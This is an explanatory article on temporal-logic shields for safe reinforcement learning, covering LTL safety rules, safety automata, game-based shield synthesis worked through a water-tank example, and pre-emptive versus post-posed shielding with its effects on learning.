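# Temporal-logic shields for reinforcement learning and language-driven robot tasks

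## What is a shield, and which ideas does it rest on?

A shield is a software component that stops a decision-making program from carrying out unsafe actions while it runs. The program is usually a reinforcement learner, though more recently it may be a robot planner built on a language model. Engineers compute the shield beforehand from a safety rule in a formal logic and a simplified model of the environment, and they do not need to know how the program makes its choices. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the safety guarantee is relative to the model, so a shield gives no protection against a hazard that the model leaves out.

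### Why a learner needs one

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. The agent looks for a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximises the expected return Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

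The agent does not know the transition probabilities at the start and has to learn what actions do by taking them, which makes exploration unsafe. For example, a kitchen robot that doesn't know what a hot pan does to a plastic worktop can find out only by putting one on the other. Even after training, an agent that always takes the best action it knows of may choose an unsafe one, as Könighofer and colleagues point out.

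An obvious way to discourage harm is to subtract from the agent's reward whenever it does harm. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with and without a shield in a grid world where the agent flies a delivery drone past buildings and a second drone. The agent earned a reward at the target, lost reward for each collision and lost a little for every step. Without a shield, it eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only by having many of them during training. With a shield that assumed the second drone was trying to hit the first, the agent had no collisions and converged in a fraction of the time. The speed-up was partly due to the choice of task, because avoiding the other drone was the hard part and the shield handled it.

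A more careful alternative separates harm from reward. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises expected return while keeping expected total cost below a threshold. In practice the two are often combined again, because Lagrangian methods, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them, turn the constraint into a penalty in the reward, with a weight that the algorithm adjusts. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, object that the constraint limits cost only in expectation. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, a threshold of 0.05 permits a collision in one run out of twenty.

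Blocking avoids this, but it can also rule out the best permitted policy. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example with two actions and a cost threshold of 0.5, in which the best permitted policy takes each action half the time and earns an expected reward of 0.5. A classic shield would block the costly action, so no shielded learner could find that policy. Whether this is a defect depends on what the cost represents, since a limit on the average is sensible for battery wear but poor for scalding people.

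### Writing household rules in temporal logic

A program can use a rule to block actions only if the rule is exact. Such rules are built from atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false in each state, such as *kitchen* (the robot is in the kitchen), *stove_on*, *oven_open* and *gloves_on*. A labelling function labels each state with the propositions that are true there. As the robot moves from state to state, these labels form a sequence called a trace, such as {kitchen, stove_on}, then {kitchen} once the stove is off, then the empty set once the robot is in the hall.

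Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes which traces are acceptable. It combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators about time. The definitions below of next, eventually, always and until follow *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), and the definition of weak until follows *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014).

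| Formula | Name | Holds at step i exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| X a | next | a holds at step i + 1 |
| F a | eventually | a holds at some step j ≥ i |
| G a | always | a holds at every step j ≥ i |
| a U b | until | b holds at some step j ≥ i, and a holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j |
| a W b | weak until | a U b holds, or G a holds |

The rule "never leave the kitchen while the stove is on" forbids a step out of the room, so we need the next operator X to express it as G((kitchen ∧ stove_on) → X kitchen). The simpler formula G(stove_on → kitchen) is violated if somebody else lights the stove while the robot is in the hall, even though the robot has not left the kitchen while the stove was on.

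"No opening the oven before the gloves are on" is a rule about order. The strong until formula, ¬oven_open U gloves_on, also requires the gloves to go on eventually, so a robot that only ever vacuums the bedroom would violate it. The weak until formula, ¬oven_open W gloves_on, allows the robot to never put the gloves on if it never opens the oven, which is surely what the householder meant.

Even the weak version permits more than it seems to. The oven door may open at the same step the gloves first go on. After that step the formula no longer restricts the robot, which may take the gloves off and open the oven with bare grippers. Requiring gloves at every opening takes a different formula, G(oven_open → gloves_on). Specialists also get formulas wrong. An example in the tutorial by Tumova and colleagues translates "avoid the epoxy floor" as ¬G epoxy, which only forbids standing on epoxy forever.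 The correct formula is G ¬epoxy.

### Safety and liveness

A shield must make each decision knowing only what has happened so far, which limits the kind of rule it can enforce. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) set out the standard form of the relevant distinction, between safety and liveness properties. A property is a safety property if every infinite sequence that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

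Both household rules are safety properties. Once the robot steps into the hall with the stove on, nothing it does later can undo the breach. "The stove is eventually off", F ¬stove_on, is a liveness property, because however long the stove has been on, the robot might still turn it off at the next step. Adding a deadline, as in "the stove is off within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because any violation can be observed once the ten minutes have passed.

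Alpern and Schneider use until as their example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness. They split it into a safety part, which forbids breaking the order, and a liveness part, which requires the awaited event to happen. In the notation above, a U b is equivalent to (a W b) ∧ F b. They prove that every property can be split this way, so a designer with a mixed rule can in principle use a shield for the safety part and leave the rest to the learner. *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2021) proves that a formula describes a safety property if it uses only atomic propositions and their negations, "and", "or", next, always and weak until. The kitchen and glove rules both meet this condition once we rewrite "if … then" with "not" and "or".

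Shields can also help a little with liveness. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must eventually reach its destination. A shield can keep the drone from draining its battery on the way, which would make arrival impossible. To conclude that the drone will arrive, we must also assume something about the agent, for instance that it keeps trying random actions now and then.

### The rule as a machine

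Every LTL safety property has an equivalent safety automaton, a finite state machine that reads the trace one label at a time and tracks whether the property has been violated. Alshiekh and colleagues define the automaton by a set of states, an initial state, an alphabet of possible labels, a transition function and a subset of safe states. A trace satisfies the property if the automaton never leaves the safe states.

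For the glove rule three states are enough. Call them Waiting, Cleared and Error, with Waiting as the initial state.

- In Waiting, a reading with the gloves off and the oven closed leaves the machine where it is. A reading with the gloves on moves it to Cleared, whatever the oven is doing. A reading with the gloves off and the oven open moves it to Error.
- In Cleared, every reading leads back to Cleared, since the rule has no more to ask.
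- In Error, every reading leads back to Error, which is the sense in which a bad prefix is beyond repair.

Waiting and Cleared are the safe states. (Goodall and Belardinelli use the opposite convention. Their automaton accepts exactly the bad prefixes, so acceptance means violation.) The states serve as memory, which is needed because the current reading alone doesn't determine whether the rule is violated. An open oven with no gloves in sight is a violation in Waiting but is allowed in Cleared.

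An automaton alone detects a violation only when it happens, which is often too late to act. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Computing a shield that acts early enough requires the model of the environment as well as the automaton, and amounts to solving a game between the agent and its environment.

### Signals and finite traces

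LTL uses yes-or-no statements at discrete steps, whereas signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued signals in continuous time. STL's basic statements are thresholds of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, and its temporal operators can carry time intervals. For example, if μ is the distance from a robot arm to the nearest person minus half a metre, G[0,60] (μ(x) ≥ 0) requires the arm to stay at least half a metre from that person throughout the next sixty seconds.

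STL also has a score, called robustness, for how strongly a signal satisfies a formula. The score is the minimum of μ over the interval for "always" and the maximum for "eventually". If the arm's closest approach is 0.7 metres, the clearance rule scores +0.2; if it is 0.4 metres, the rule scores −0.1. STL's added expressiveness makes verification and synthesis harder. Tumova and colleagues note that both are generally decidable for LTL and generally undecidable for STL. LTL also works well with the finite graphs and games that classic shields use.

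The other adjustment is to interpret formulas over finite traces, since standard LTL describes infinite traces and a robot's task ends. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines what the same formulas mean when the trace has a last step. "Always" then means at every step up to and including the last, and "eventually" means at the last step or earlier. Some formulas change meaning altogether. On an infinite trace, G F check_stove requires the robot to check the stove infinitely often, but on a finite trace it requires only that the robot be checking the stove at the last step.

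On a finite trace, X a ("next a") requires that there be a next step, so the kitchen rule as written above fails if the errand ends with the robot standing beside a lit stove. Replacing X with a weak next, ¬X¬a, fixes this because weak next holds automatically at the last step. Weak until needs no such change. In the finite version that *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) sets out, it keeps its two alternatives, with "always" running to the end of the trace. A finite reading also makes "the stove is eventually off" checkable on a completed plan, because the plan has failed if the stove was never off at any step.

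### Where the idea came from

Components that only forbid actions existed before they were used in machine learning. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham modelled systems such as factories as generators of event sequences. They divided events into controllable ones, which an external supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breakdown, which it cannot. Wonham, Cai and Rudie recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018) that the word "supervisor" was chosen to distinguish this component from a controller, which conventionally forces events to happen. They also recall that one anonymous reviewer said finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and that the paper was not accepted until it reached a third journal.

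A supervisor that disables everything it can is often safe, but it is useless, so the theory looks for the least restrictive supervisor that still enforces the specification. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* illustrates this with a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze of one-way doors. The supervisor can shut all but one of the doors. The animals must never share a room, must always be able to get back to where they started, and should otherwise have as much freedom as possible. In the solution, either animal may leave its room first. If the cat does, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse does, the supervisor keeps the cat shut in and lets the mouse visit only rooms from which it can return.

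The word "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits too complex to verify as a whole. Their example is a traffic-light controller for a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and there must be an all-red phase before green passes from one road to the other. Earlier methods of runtime enforcement halted the offending program, suppressed or inserted actions, or buffered actions until they were known to be harmless. These methods don't work for a traffic light, which has to show a signal at every time step. The shield therefore corrects a wrong output in the same step. Bloem and colleagues require that the combined system satisfy the properties and that its output deviate from the original design's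 only when necessary and as little as possible.

The second requirement, minimal interference, made shields attractive for learning agents, which need room to experiment. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017. The hardware shield had worked from the properties and the circuit's inputs and outputs. The new one also needed an abstraction of the environment, because an agent's actions have consequences outside the agent. The shield could act before or after the agent chose an action, and it was meant to apply during training as well as in use. Accounts differ slightly on which paper came first. Goodall and Belardinelli credit the 2017 paper, while Könighofer and colleagues date the first shielded reinforcement learning to 2018 and cite another paper led by Könighofer, who also co-authored the 2017 one. They add that Fulton and Platzer independently developed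 a related scheme for continuous systems, using a theorem prover for verification. Shielded reinforcement learning was first applied to computer games, and only later to robots and self-driving cars.

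## How is a shield computed from a temporal-logic rule?

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from two finite machines: the rule's safety automaton and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of everything the environment might do. The algorithm runs the two side by side, treats the result as a game between the agent and its environment, and finds the positions from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield then permits exactly the actions that keep the game in those positions.

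The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent controls only the inflow valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, whatever the agent does. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, so it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but computing the shield requires no information about the heater.

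### Two machines and their product

With one time step per second, the rule for the tank is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) ∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

The third part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, and the fourth does the same for opening.

*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) describes one way to turn such a formula into an automaton. The method negates the formula, builds a finite automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes, and then deletes the accepting states and every transition into them. The remaining automaton can run forever on a trace only if the trace satisfies the rule. For the tank, its states have to record the valve setting and how long it has been in place, up to three seconds. The automaton distinguishes only three ranges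 of water level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. The first and last violate the rule.

The abstraction is also a safety automaton, but it models the environment. An observer function gives each state of the real environment a label from a finite set L, and the abstraction reads these labels together with the agent's actions. It must stay in its safe states on every run that the real environment can produce. If it leaves them, the environment has done something the model excludes. The tank's abstraction tracks the water level. It allows a net change of 0 to +2 litres over each second the valve is open, and −1 to 0 litres over each second it is closed. Such a model is much harder to build for a robot than for a tank.

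Write Q for the states of the rule automaton, q₀ for its initial state, δ for its transition function and F for its safe states. Write M, m₀, τ and N for the same parts of the abstraction, and A for the set of actions. The product game then has these components:

- **Positions:** G = Q × M, with initial position g₀ = (q₀, m₀).
- **Moves:** move((q, m), l, a) = (δ(q, (l, a)), τ(m, (l, a))).
- **Safe positions:** S = (F × M) ∪ (Q × (M ∖ N)).

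In each round, the environment picks a label l and the agent responds with an action a. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every behaviour the model allows, however improbable. In the water-tank example, the game has 602 positions after Alshiekh and colleagues merge all rule violations into one error position and all departures from the model into another, which they call the paradise state. The remaining 600 is consistent with 100 water levels times six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two, or at least three seconds).

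### When the environment leaves the model

The second half of the safe set makes a position safe whenever the abstraction has left N, even if the rule is already broken. Without it, the environment could win by an impossible move, such as filling the tank from 50 litres to the brim in one second. No valve setting prevents that, so the agent would lose from every position and no shield would exist for any useful rule. Counting such runs as wins for the agent restricts the game to behaviour that the model allows.

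The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. Suppose the inflow pipe actually delivers 3 litres per second. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, which the shield permits, and with no outflow the level is 96 a second later, where the model allows at most 95. The game is now in the paradise state, where the agent has already won, so every action counts as safe and the shield blocks nothing from then on. Protection therefore ends at the first departure from the model instead of weakening gradually as the model gets worse.

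Reaching the paradise state proves that the abstraction is wrong, so a designer can attach an alarm to that state, but the formulas provide no remedy. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for the related case in which a running system is outside the region where safety is certain. The fallback might be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or whichever action is least dangerous.

### Working backwards

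A position can be safe now and still be hopeless, like that of the car that brakes too late for the cliff. The algorithm therefore looks for the winning region W, the set of positions from which the agent can avoid the error forever, whatever the environment does. Zhu and colleagues compute it by starting from all the safe positions and striking out the hopeless ones. In the notation above:

- W₀ = S
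- Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : for every label l there is an action a with move(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}

Wᵢ holds the positions from which the agent can survive at least i more rounds. The sets can only shrink and the game is finite, so after at most |G| iterations they reach a fixed point, W. If g₀ is not in W, the rule is unrealizable for this model and no shield can be built. Zhu and colleagues check this after every iteration and stop as soon as g₀ is removed.

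The same computation can also be done by growing a set of losing positions. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone in a south-west wind. The cell beside a building is losing because, whether the drone flies north or east, the wind can push it into the wall. The next round adds cells from which the wind can force the drone into a losing cell, and the round after that adds cells three steps from the crash. In their version the drone moves first and the wind responds, so a position is losing if for every action there is a bad response. In the tank game the agent sees the label before it acts, so a position is losing if there is a label for which every action is bad.

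Once W is known, the shield is a single formula. In position g, after label l, the permitted actions are

permitted(g, l) = {a ∈ A : move(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

### The tank in numbers

For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues report that the shield stops the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres and, when the water runs low, keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Both limits follow from the rule that the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after it is switched. In the worst case, the tank gains 2 litres per second with no outflow while the valve is open, and loses 1 litre per second while it is closed.

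| Decision | Level after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Does the shield permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open at 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 | yes |
| Open at 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 | no |
| Close at 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Close at 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

The iteration finds these limits by working backward from the last second the valve must stay open. The first round removes the positions where the valve must stay open for one more second and the level is above 97 litres. The second removes those with two seconds to go and a level above 95. Opening the valve at 94 litres can lead to 96 litres with two seconds to go, so the shield blocks it. The position at 94 litres with the valve closed stays in W, since the agent can leave the valve closed.

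Looking three seconds ahead is enough here only because the agent can always recover afterwards. It can close the valve at 99 litres, so the level cannot rise, and open it at 1 litre, where even the smallest inflow matches the largest outflow, so the level cannot fall.

A monitor that checks only whether the next step would break the rule lets the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because one second of full inflow brings the level to 99. A second later, leaving the valve open risks an overflow, and closing it breaks the three-second rule. Bloem and colleagues give a smaller example, a rule automaton with two safe states and an error state. In the first safe state, the circuit's output can prevent a move to the second. In the second, only the input determines whether the error state comes next. A shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to act before the automaton enters the second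 state, even though that state does not itself violate the rule.

A longer look-ahead would help the monitor with this tank, but no fixed length is enough for every tank. If the outflow could reach 2 litres per second, the level would fall by a litre every second in the worst case, even with the valve open. Starting from 50 litres, a monitor that looks ten seconds ahead would find nothing wrong. The backward iteration would remove one level after another until it removed the initial position, which shows that no shield could keep the tank from running dry.

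### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues state three assumptions: the environment is a Markov decision process, the abstraction is correct for it, and the learner can take both the environment's state and the shield's state as input. The third matters for whether learning converges, but the safety proof does not use it. The proof does need three conditions they do not list: the initial position must lie in W, the labels must be true (if a level sensor stuck, the safety guarantee would no longer hold), and the system must execute only actions the shield has permitted.

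The shield is correct because the run stays in W, where every position is safe. The run stays in W by induction, since it starts there and the shield permits only actions that lead from W back into W. A position is safe if either the rule automaton is in a safe state or the abstraction has left N. A correct abstraction never leaves N on a real run, so the rule automaton is in a safe state at every step and the trace satisfies the rule. The argument does not depend on how the agent chooses actions, so it covers untrained, trained and random agents.

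The shield also never deadlocks. This needs a separate proof because a shield that forbade every action would satisfy the first one. W is a fixed point, so for each position in W and each label, at least one action leads back into W, and the list of permitted actions is never empty. The proof assumes that the machine can execute every action in A at any time, which would be false if a valve jammed.

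*Minimal interference* is harder to prove because it concerns blocked actions, which are never executed. Suppose the shield blocks an action a after some history. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment from the abstraction, in which every continuation the abstraction allows has the same positive probability at each step. This environment fits the abstraction and everything observed so far. Since the shield blocked a, the environment player can force a violation after a, and since the rule is a safety property, the violation occurs within finitely many steps. If it takes n steps and at most k continuations are possible at each, the probability of a violation is at least 1/kⁿ, which may be tiny but is positive, whatever the agent does later. Any shield that is correct in every environment fitting the abstraction must therefore also block a.

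The shield is thus minimal only relative to the model. If the real tank's outflow never fell below half a litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would raise the level to 98.5 litres at most. The shield would still block this action, because the abstraction also covers tanks that would overflow. A designer who knows the minimum outflow can add it to the model and recompute the shield.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) restates a known theorem from game theory that in a safety game it is enough to forbid the moves that leave the winning region. The strategies that obey this ban are exactly the winning ones. This equivalence is specific to safety games. If the agent must also visit some place infinitely often, it can stay in the winning region and never go there, so the paper adds conditions that force progress.

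Minimal interference also does not carry over automatically to richer logics. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) covers rules whose basic statements can be constraints on numbers. For these rules, finding the least restrictive shield usually takes too much computation, or the computation of the winning region may not terminate. A shield built from an incomplete list of valid responses still enforces the rule, but it interferes more than it has to. In one of the paper's examples, such a shield replaces a harmless output of 2 with −1.

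### What it costs

Solving the game takes relatively little computation. Bloem and colleagues give the time for a safety game as O(states + edges), so doubling the game graph roughly doubles the work. Zhu and colleagues reach linear time by rewriting the game as a set of Horn clauses, a restricted kind of logical formula that solvers can process in one pass. Alshiekh and colleagues needed less than a second for the tank on a desktop computer, and 2 seconds for a 9-by-9 grid world with walls and bombs. In use, the shield only has to update its position in the game and look up which actions are permitted there.

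The graph can become very large because, in the worst case, the size of the rule automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, one with several possible next states, causes one exponential increase, and making that automaton deterministic causes the other. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) notes that no method can avoid this in general. Short rules rarely come near the bound, but their automaton sizes multiply when the rules are combined. Ten rules like the glove rule, with two safe states each, can make the game up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large as the abstraction alone.

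Synthesizing a shield for a learning agent still takes less computation than synthesizing the earlier kind for hardware. When a circuit made a mistake, the hardware shield of Bloem and colleagues had to track every state the circuit's designer might have intended, which made the synthesis time exponential in the size of the rule automaton. The shield for learning agents avoids this tracking because it continues from whatever state the executed action led to.

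In most applications the abstraction is the larger factor, and the main way to shrink it is to leave out details that don't affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the drone's destination as examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, builds a shield for the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns points by eating dots, so a full model must record whether each dot is still there, and every dot doubles the number of states. The dots don't affect whether a ghost can catch the player, and dropping them reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². This shield limits the probability of a violation, but dropping the dots would also shrink the model for a shield that rules violations out.

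A designer may also drop a feature that affects safety, provided the model then allows for every value the feature could take. For example, if households draw water mainly in the morning, a tank model without a clock must allow for an outflow of 0 to 1 litre at any hour. The guarantee still holds, but the shield is stricter at night than it needs to be.

A model of 10¹² states was still too large to analyse in one piece. Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead, left out ghosts too far away to matter in that time, handled the remaining ghosts one at a time, and computed the shield separately for each decision. Their largest maze, with four ghosts, took 269,426 computations and about six hours on a single processor core. Because of the ten-step limit, the shield ignored later dangers that the fixed point takes into account. With three or four ghosts, the shield could not keep the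 player from being encircled before it finished the game.

Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, citing this line of work. Off-the-shelf software is more limited. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, say that their tool Tempest still lists every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent sets of states by compact formulas. Zhu and colleagues had already used such methods for safety games, giving up the linear-time guarantee to avoid writing out the graph. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, instead split the model into connected parts and compute the parts' shields in parallel.

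## Should the shield act before or after the learner chooses?

Once a designer has computed the winning region W, the shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield either passes on the agent's chosen action or replaces it. Both are equally safe, since only actions that keep the game in W reach the environment, but the position affects which learning algorithms can use the shield and what the agent learns from a blocked action.

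### One winning region, two interfaces

For synthesis the two kinds are the same object, as *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out, because both come from the most permissive winning strategy. A pre-emptive shield outputs the whole set permitted(g, l) for the current game position g and label l. It then reads the agent's choice, but only to update its position in the game. A post-posed shield reads the label and the proposed action a together and outputs a single action:

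post(g, l, a) = a if a ∈ permitted(g, l), and otherwise some a′ ∈ permitted(g, l).

Suppose the water tank holds 94 litres and the valve is closed. A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list with one entry, "close". A post-posed shield lets the agent propose "open" but sends "close" to the valve instead. When there are more than two actions, the designer may have to choose a fallback, and Pranger and Könighofer list three: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent currently values most.

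A pre-emptive shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions. Two popular algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the deep Q-network (DQN), have "masked" versions that do. PPO learns a probability for each action, while DQN learns a Q-value, an estimate of the return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how masking changes each kind of algorithm. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the mask sets those of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest. If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the shield forbids the first, the agent chooses between the other two with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

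In a DQN, the mask has to apply when the agent explores at random, when it picks the action with the highest Q-value, and when it updates its estimates. The update is the easiest to overlook. It moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the maximum must cover only the actions a′ permitted in the next state s′. Otherwise the agent may credit a state with the value of an action it can never take there, so it never gets the experience that would correct the estimate.

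Post-posed shielding requires no changes to the learning algorithm. The agent chooses from the full set of actions and needs no information about the shield, so the method also works on a trained policy whose inner workings nobody can inspect. It is also often the practical choice for continuous actions such as motor torques. Krasowski and colleagues found no general and efficient way to mask a continuous range. Their own masking formula requires the permitted actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range, which can rule out many safe actions. Replacing an unsafe action requires only a test for the proposed action and one safe alternative.

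### Why learning still converges

Replacing an agent's actions might seem to undermine the mathematics of its learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues answer this by treating the shield as part of the environment. They build a product MDP whose states are pairs (s, g) of an environment state and a shield state. For a pre-emptive shield, they delete the blocked actions from each pair. For a post-posed shield every action stays, but a blocked action now has the consequences of its replacement:

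P′(s′ | (s, g), a) = P(s′ | s, post(g, l, a)), where l is the label of s.

The shield updates its state based on the executed action. Together, the environment and the shield form an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), so any algorithm proved to converge on MDPs also converges here. Tabular Q-learning, which stores one value per state and action, has such a proof under standard conditions. Deep Q-networks have no general convergence proof, and adding a shield doesn't provide one.

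The product is a single MDP only if the shield stays the same over time. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately changes the shield during training. It re-estimates the shield's model from experience and, by default, updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. While the shield is changing, the same action in the same state can have different effects in different episodes, so the product argument no longer applies.

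The learner must also see the shield's state. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres with the valve open, and each valve setting must be kept for three seconds. If the valve opened a second ago, the shield replaces "close" with "open", but if it opened ten seconds ago, "close" goes through. An agent that sees only the water level can't tell these cases apart, so its environment no longer looks like an MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the learner can do without this input when the rule needs no memory and the current label determines the abstraction's state. "Never hit a wall" can meet both conditions if the label gives the robot's position, but the three-second valve rule needs memory.

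The proof also requires that when a post-posed shield has to choose a replacement action itself, the probabilities of the candidates don't change during training, though they may depend on the state and the proposed action. It therefore doesn't cover one of Pranger and Könighofer's fallbacks, choosing the safe action with the highest current Q-value, because Q-values change as the agent learns. That fallback may still work well in practice.

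If these conditions hold, the agent converges to the best policy that the shield allows. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compare this with the best policy that never causes a failure. Their safety filters resemble post-posed shields but work directly on the original system, which may be continuous, instead of on a finite abstraction. They prove that if a policy is within ε of optimal with the filter in place, deploying it with the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's. The theorem requires a filter that intervenes only when an action would leave the set of all states from which the system can be kept safe. A shield built from a cautious abstraction also blocks some safe actions, and the agent loses any reward those actions would have earned, however long it trains.

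### Credit for an action that never happened

When the shield replaces an action, the agent has proposed one action and received the reward for another. It can safely use that reward to update its estimate for the executed action. It is less clear what the agent should record for the proposed action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either a punishment or the reward that the replacement earned.

In the tank example at 94 litres, suppose a Q-learner proposes "open" and the shield executes "close". Closing uses 2 units of energy, for a reward of −2, and the discounted value of the next state is −18, so "close" is worth −20. If "open" receives the same reward, it is also worth −20, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer the safe action and may keep proposing the unsafe one half the time. Replacing the reward with a punishment of −10 makes "open" worth −28, and the agent learns to avoid it. But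 a punishment of only −1 makes "open" worth −19, so the agent learns to prefer the proposal that the shield always blocks. Adding the punishment to the earned reward prevents this, because the blocked proposal is then always worth less than the action executed in its place.

Krasowski and colleagues tested such choices on two control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each. On the quadrotor, adding a penalty to the earned reward gave the highest performance and the fewest interventions, both when the safety mechanism replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one and when it moved the action to the nearest safe one. Updating the agent with the executed action hurt with random replacement but helped when the mechanism chose the nearest safe action.

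The harm was most visible with PPO. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but the shield may substitute an action that the policy would hardly ever choose. Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action chosen by the shield. That advice therefore suits methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, better than it suits PPO.

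The credit problem is worse with continuous actions. If a shield limits a robot arm to 0.5 metres per second, proposals of 0.6 and 3 metres per second both become 0.5 and earn the same return, so the agent can't tell that 0.6 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction lets the agent distinguish the two proposals. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents trained with such a penalty often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none.

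### The shield has to stay on

A policy trained with a shield may be unsafe without it, whether a blocked proposal earns its replacement's reward or a penalty. If it earns the replacement's reward, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals, because the shield makes them harmless. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals, but the agent learns about it only by making them, and training may never cover every state.

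An agent trained behind a pre-emptive shield learns even less about forbidden actions, because it never tries one. Suppose its Q-values start at zero and every action it takes in the tank uses energy, which is penalized. The permitted actions soon have negative values, while the forbidden ones stay at zero. If the mask were removed, the agent would pick a forbidden action because it has the highest Q-value.

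Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) looked for this effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. They trained deep Q-learning agents without a shield, with a shield that only blocked actions, and with one that also gave negative rewards for blocked actions. Both kinds of shield improved performance during learning. Yet in most experiments the final policies from shielded training, even with negative rewards, behaved less safely than those of the unshielded agents, which had experienced the consequences of unsafe moves.

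If a designer wants to remove the shield, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes doing so gradually, by having the shield act with a probability that falls over time. The agent then increasingly experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. This gives up the guarantee during the transition, and the paper suggests it for shields that are stricter than necessary, where entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not critical.

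Adding a shield only after training keeps the system safe but may reduce its performance, since the agent optimised its policy for a world without corrections. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared the two schedules on several control problems, including two industrial ones, and got better results when the shield was present from the start. (They call a shield added after training a "post-shield", which is a statement about when it is added. A post-posed shield in the sense used here can be present throughout training.)

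### Ranked proposals

A post-posed shield interferes less if the agent proposes more than one action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent rank several actions, best first. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and picks one of its own only if every ranked action is unsafe. In that case, an agent that ranked three actions can make four updates after a single step, one for each rejected action and one for the action the shield executed.

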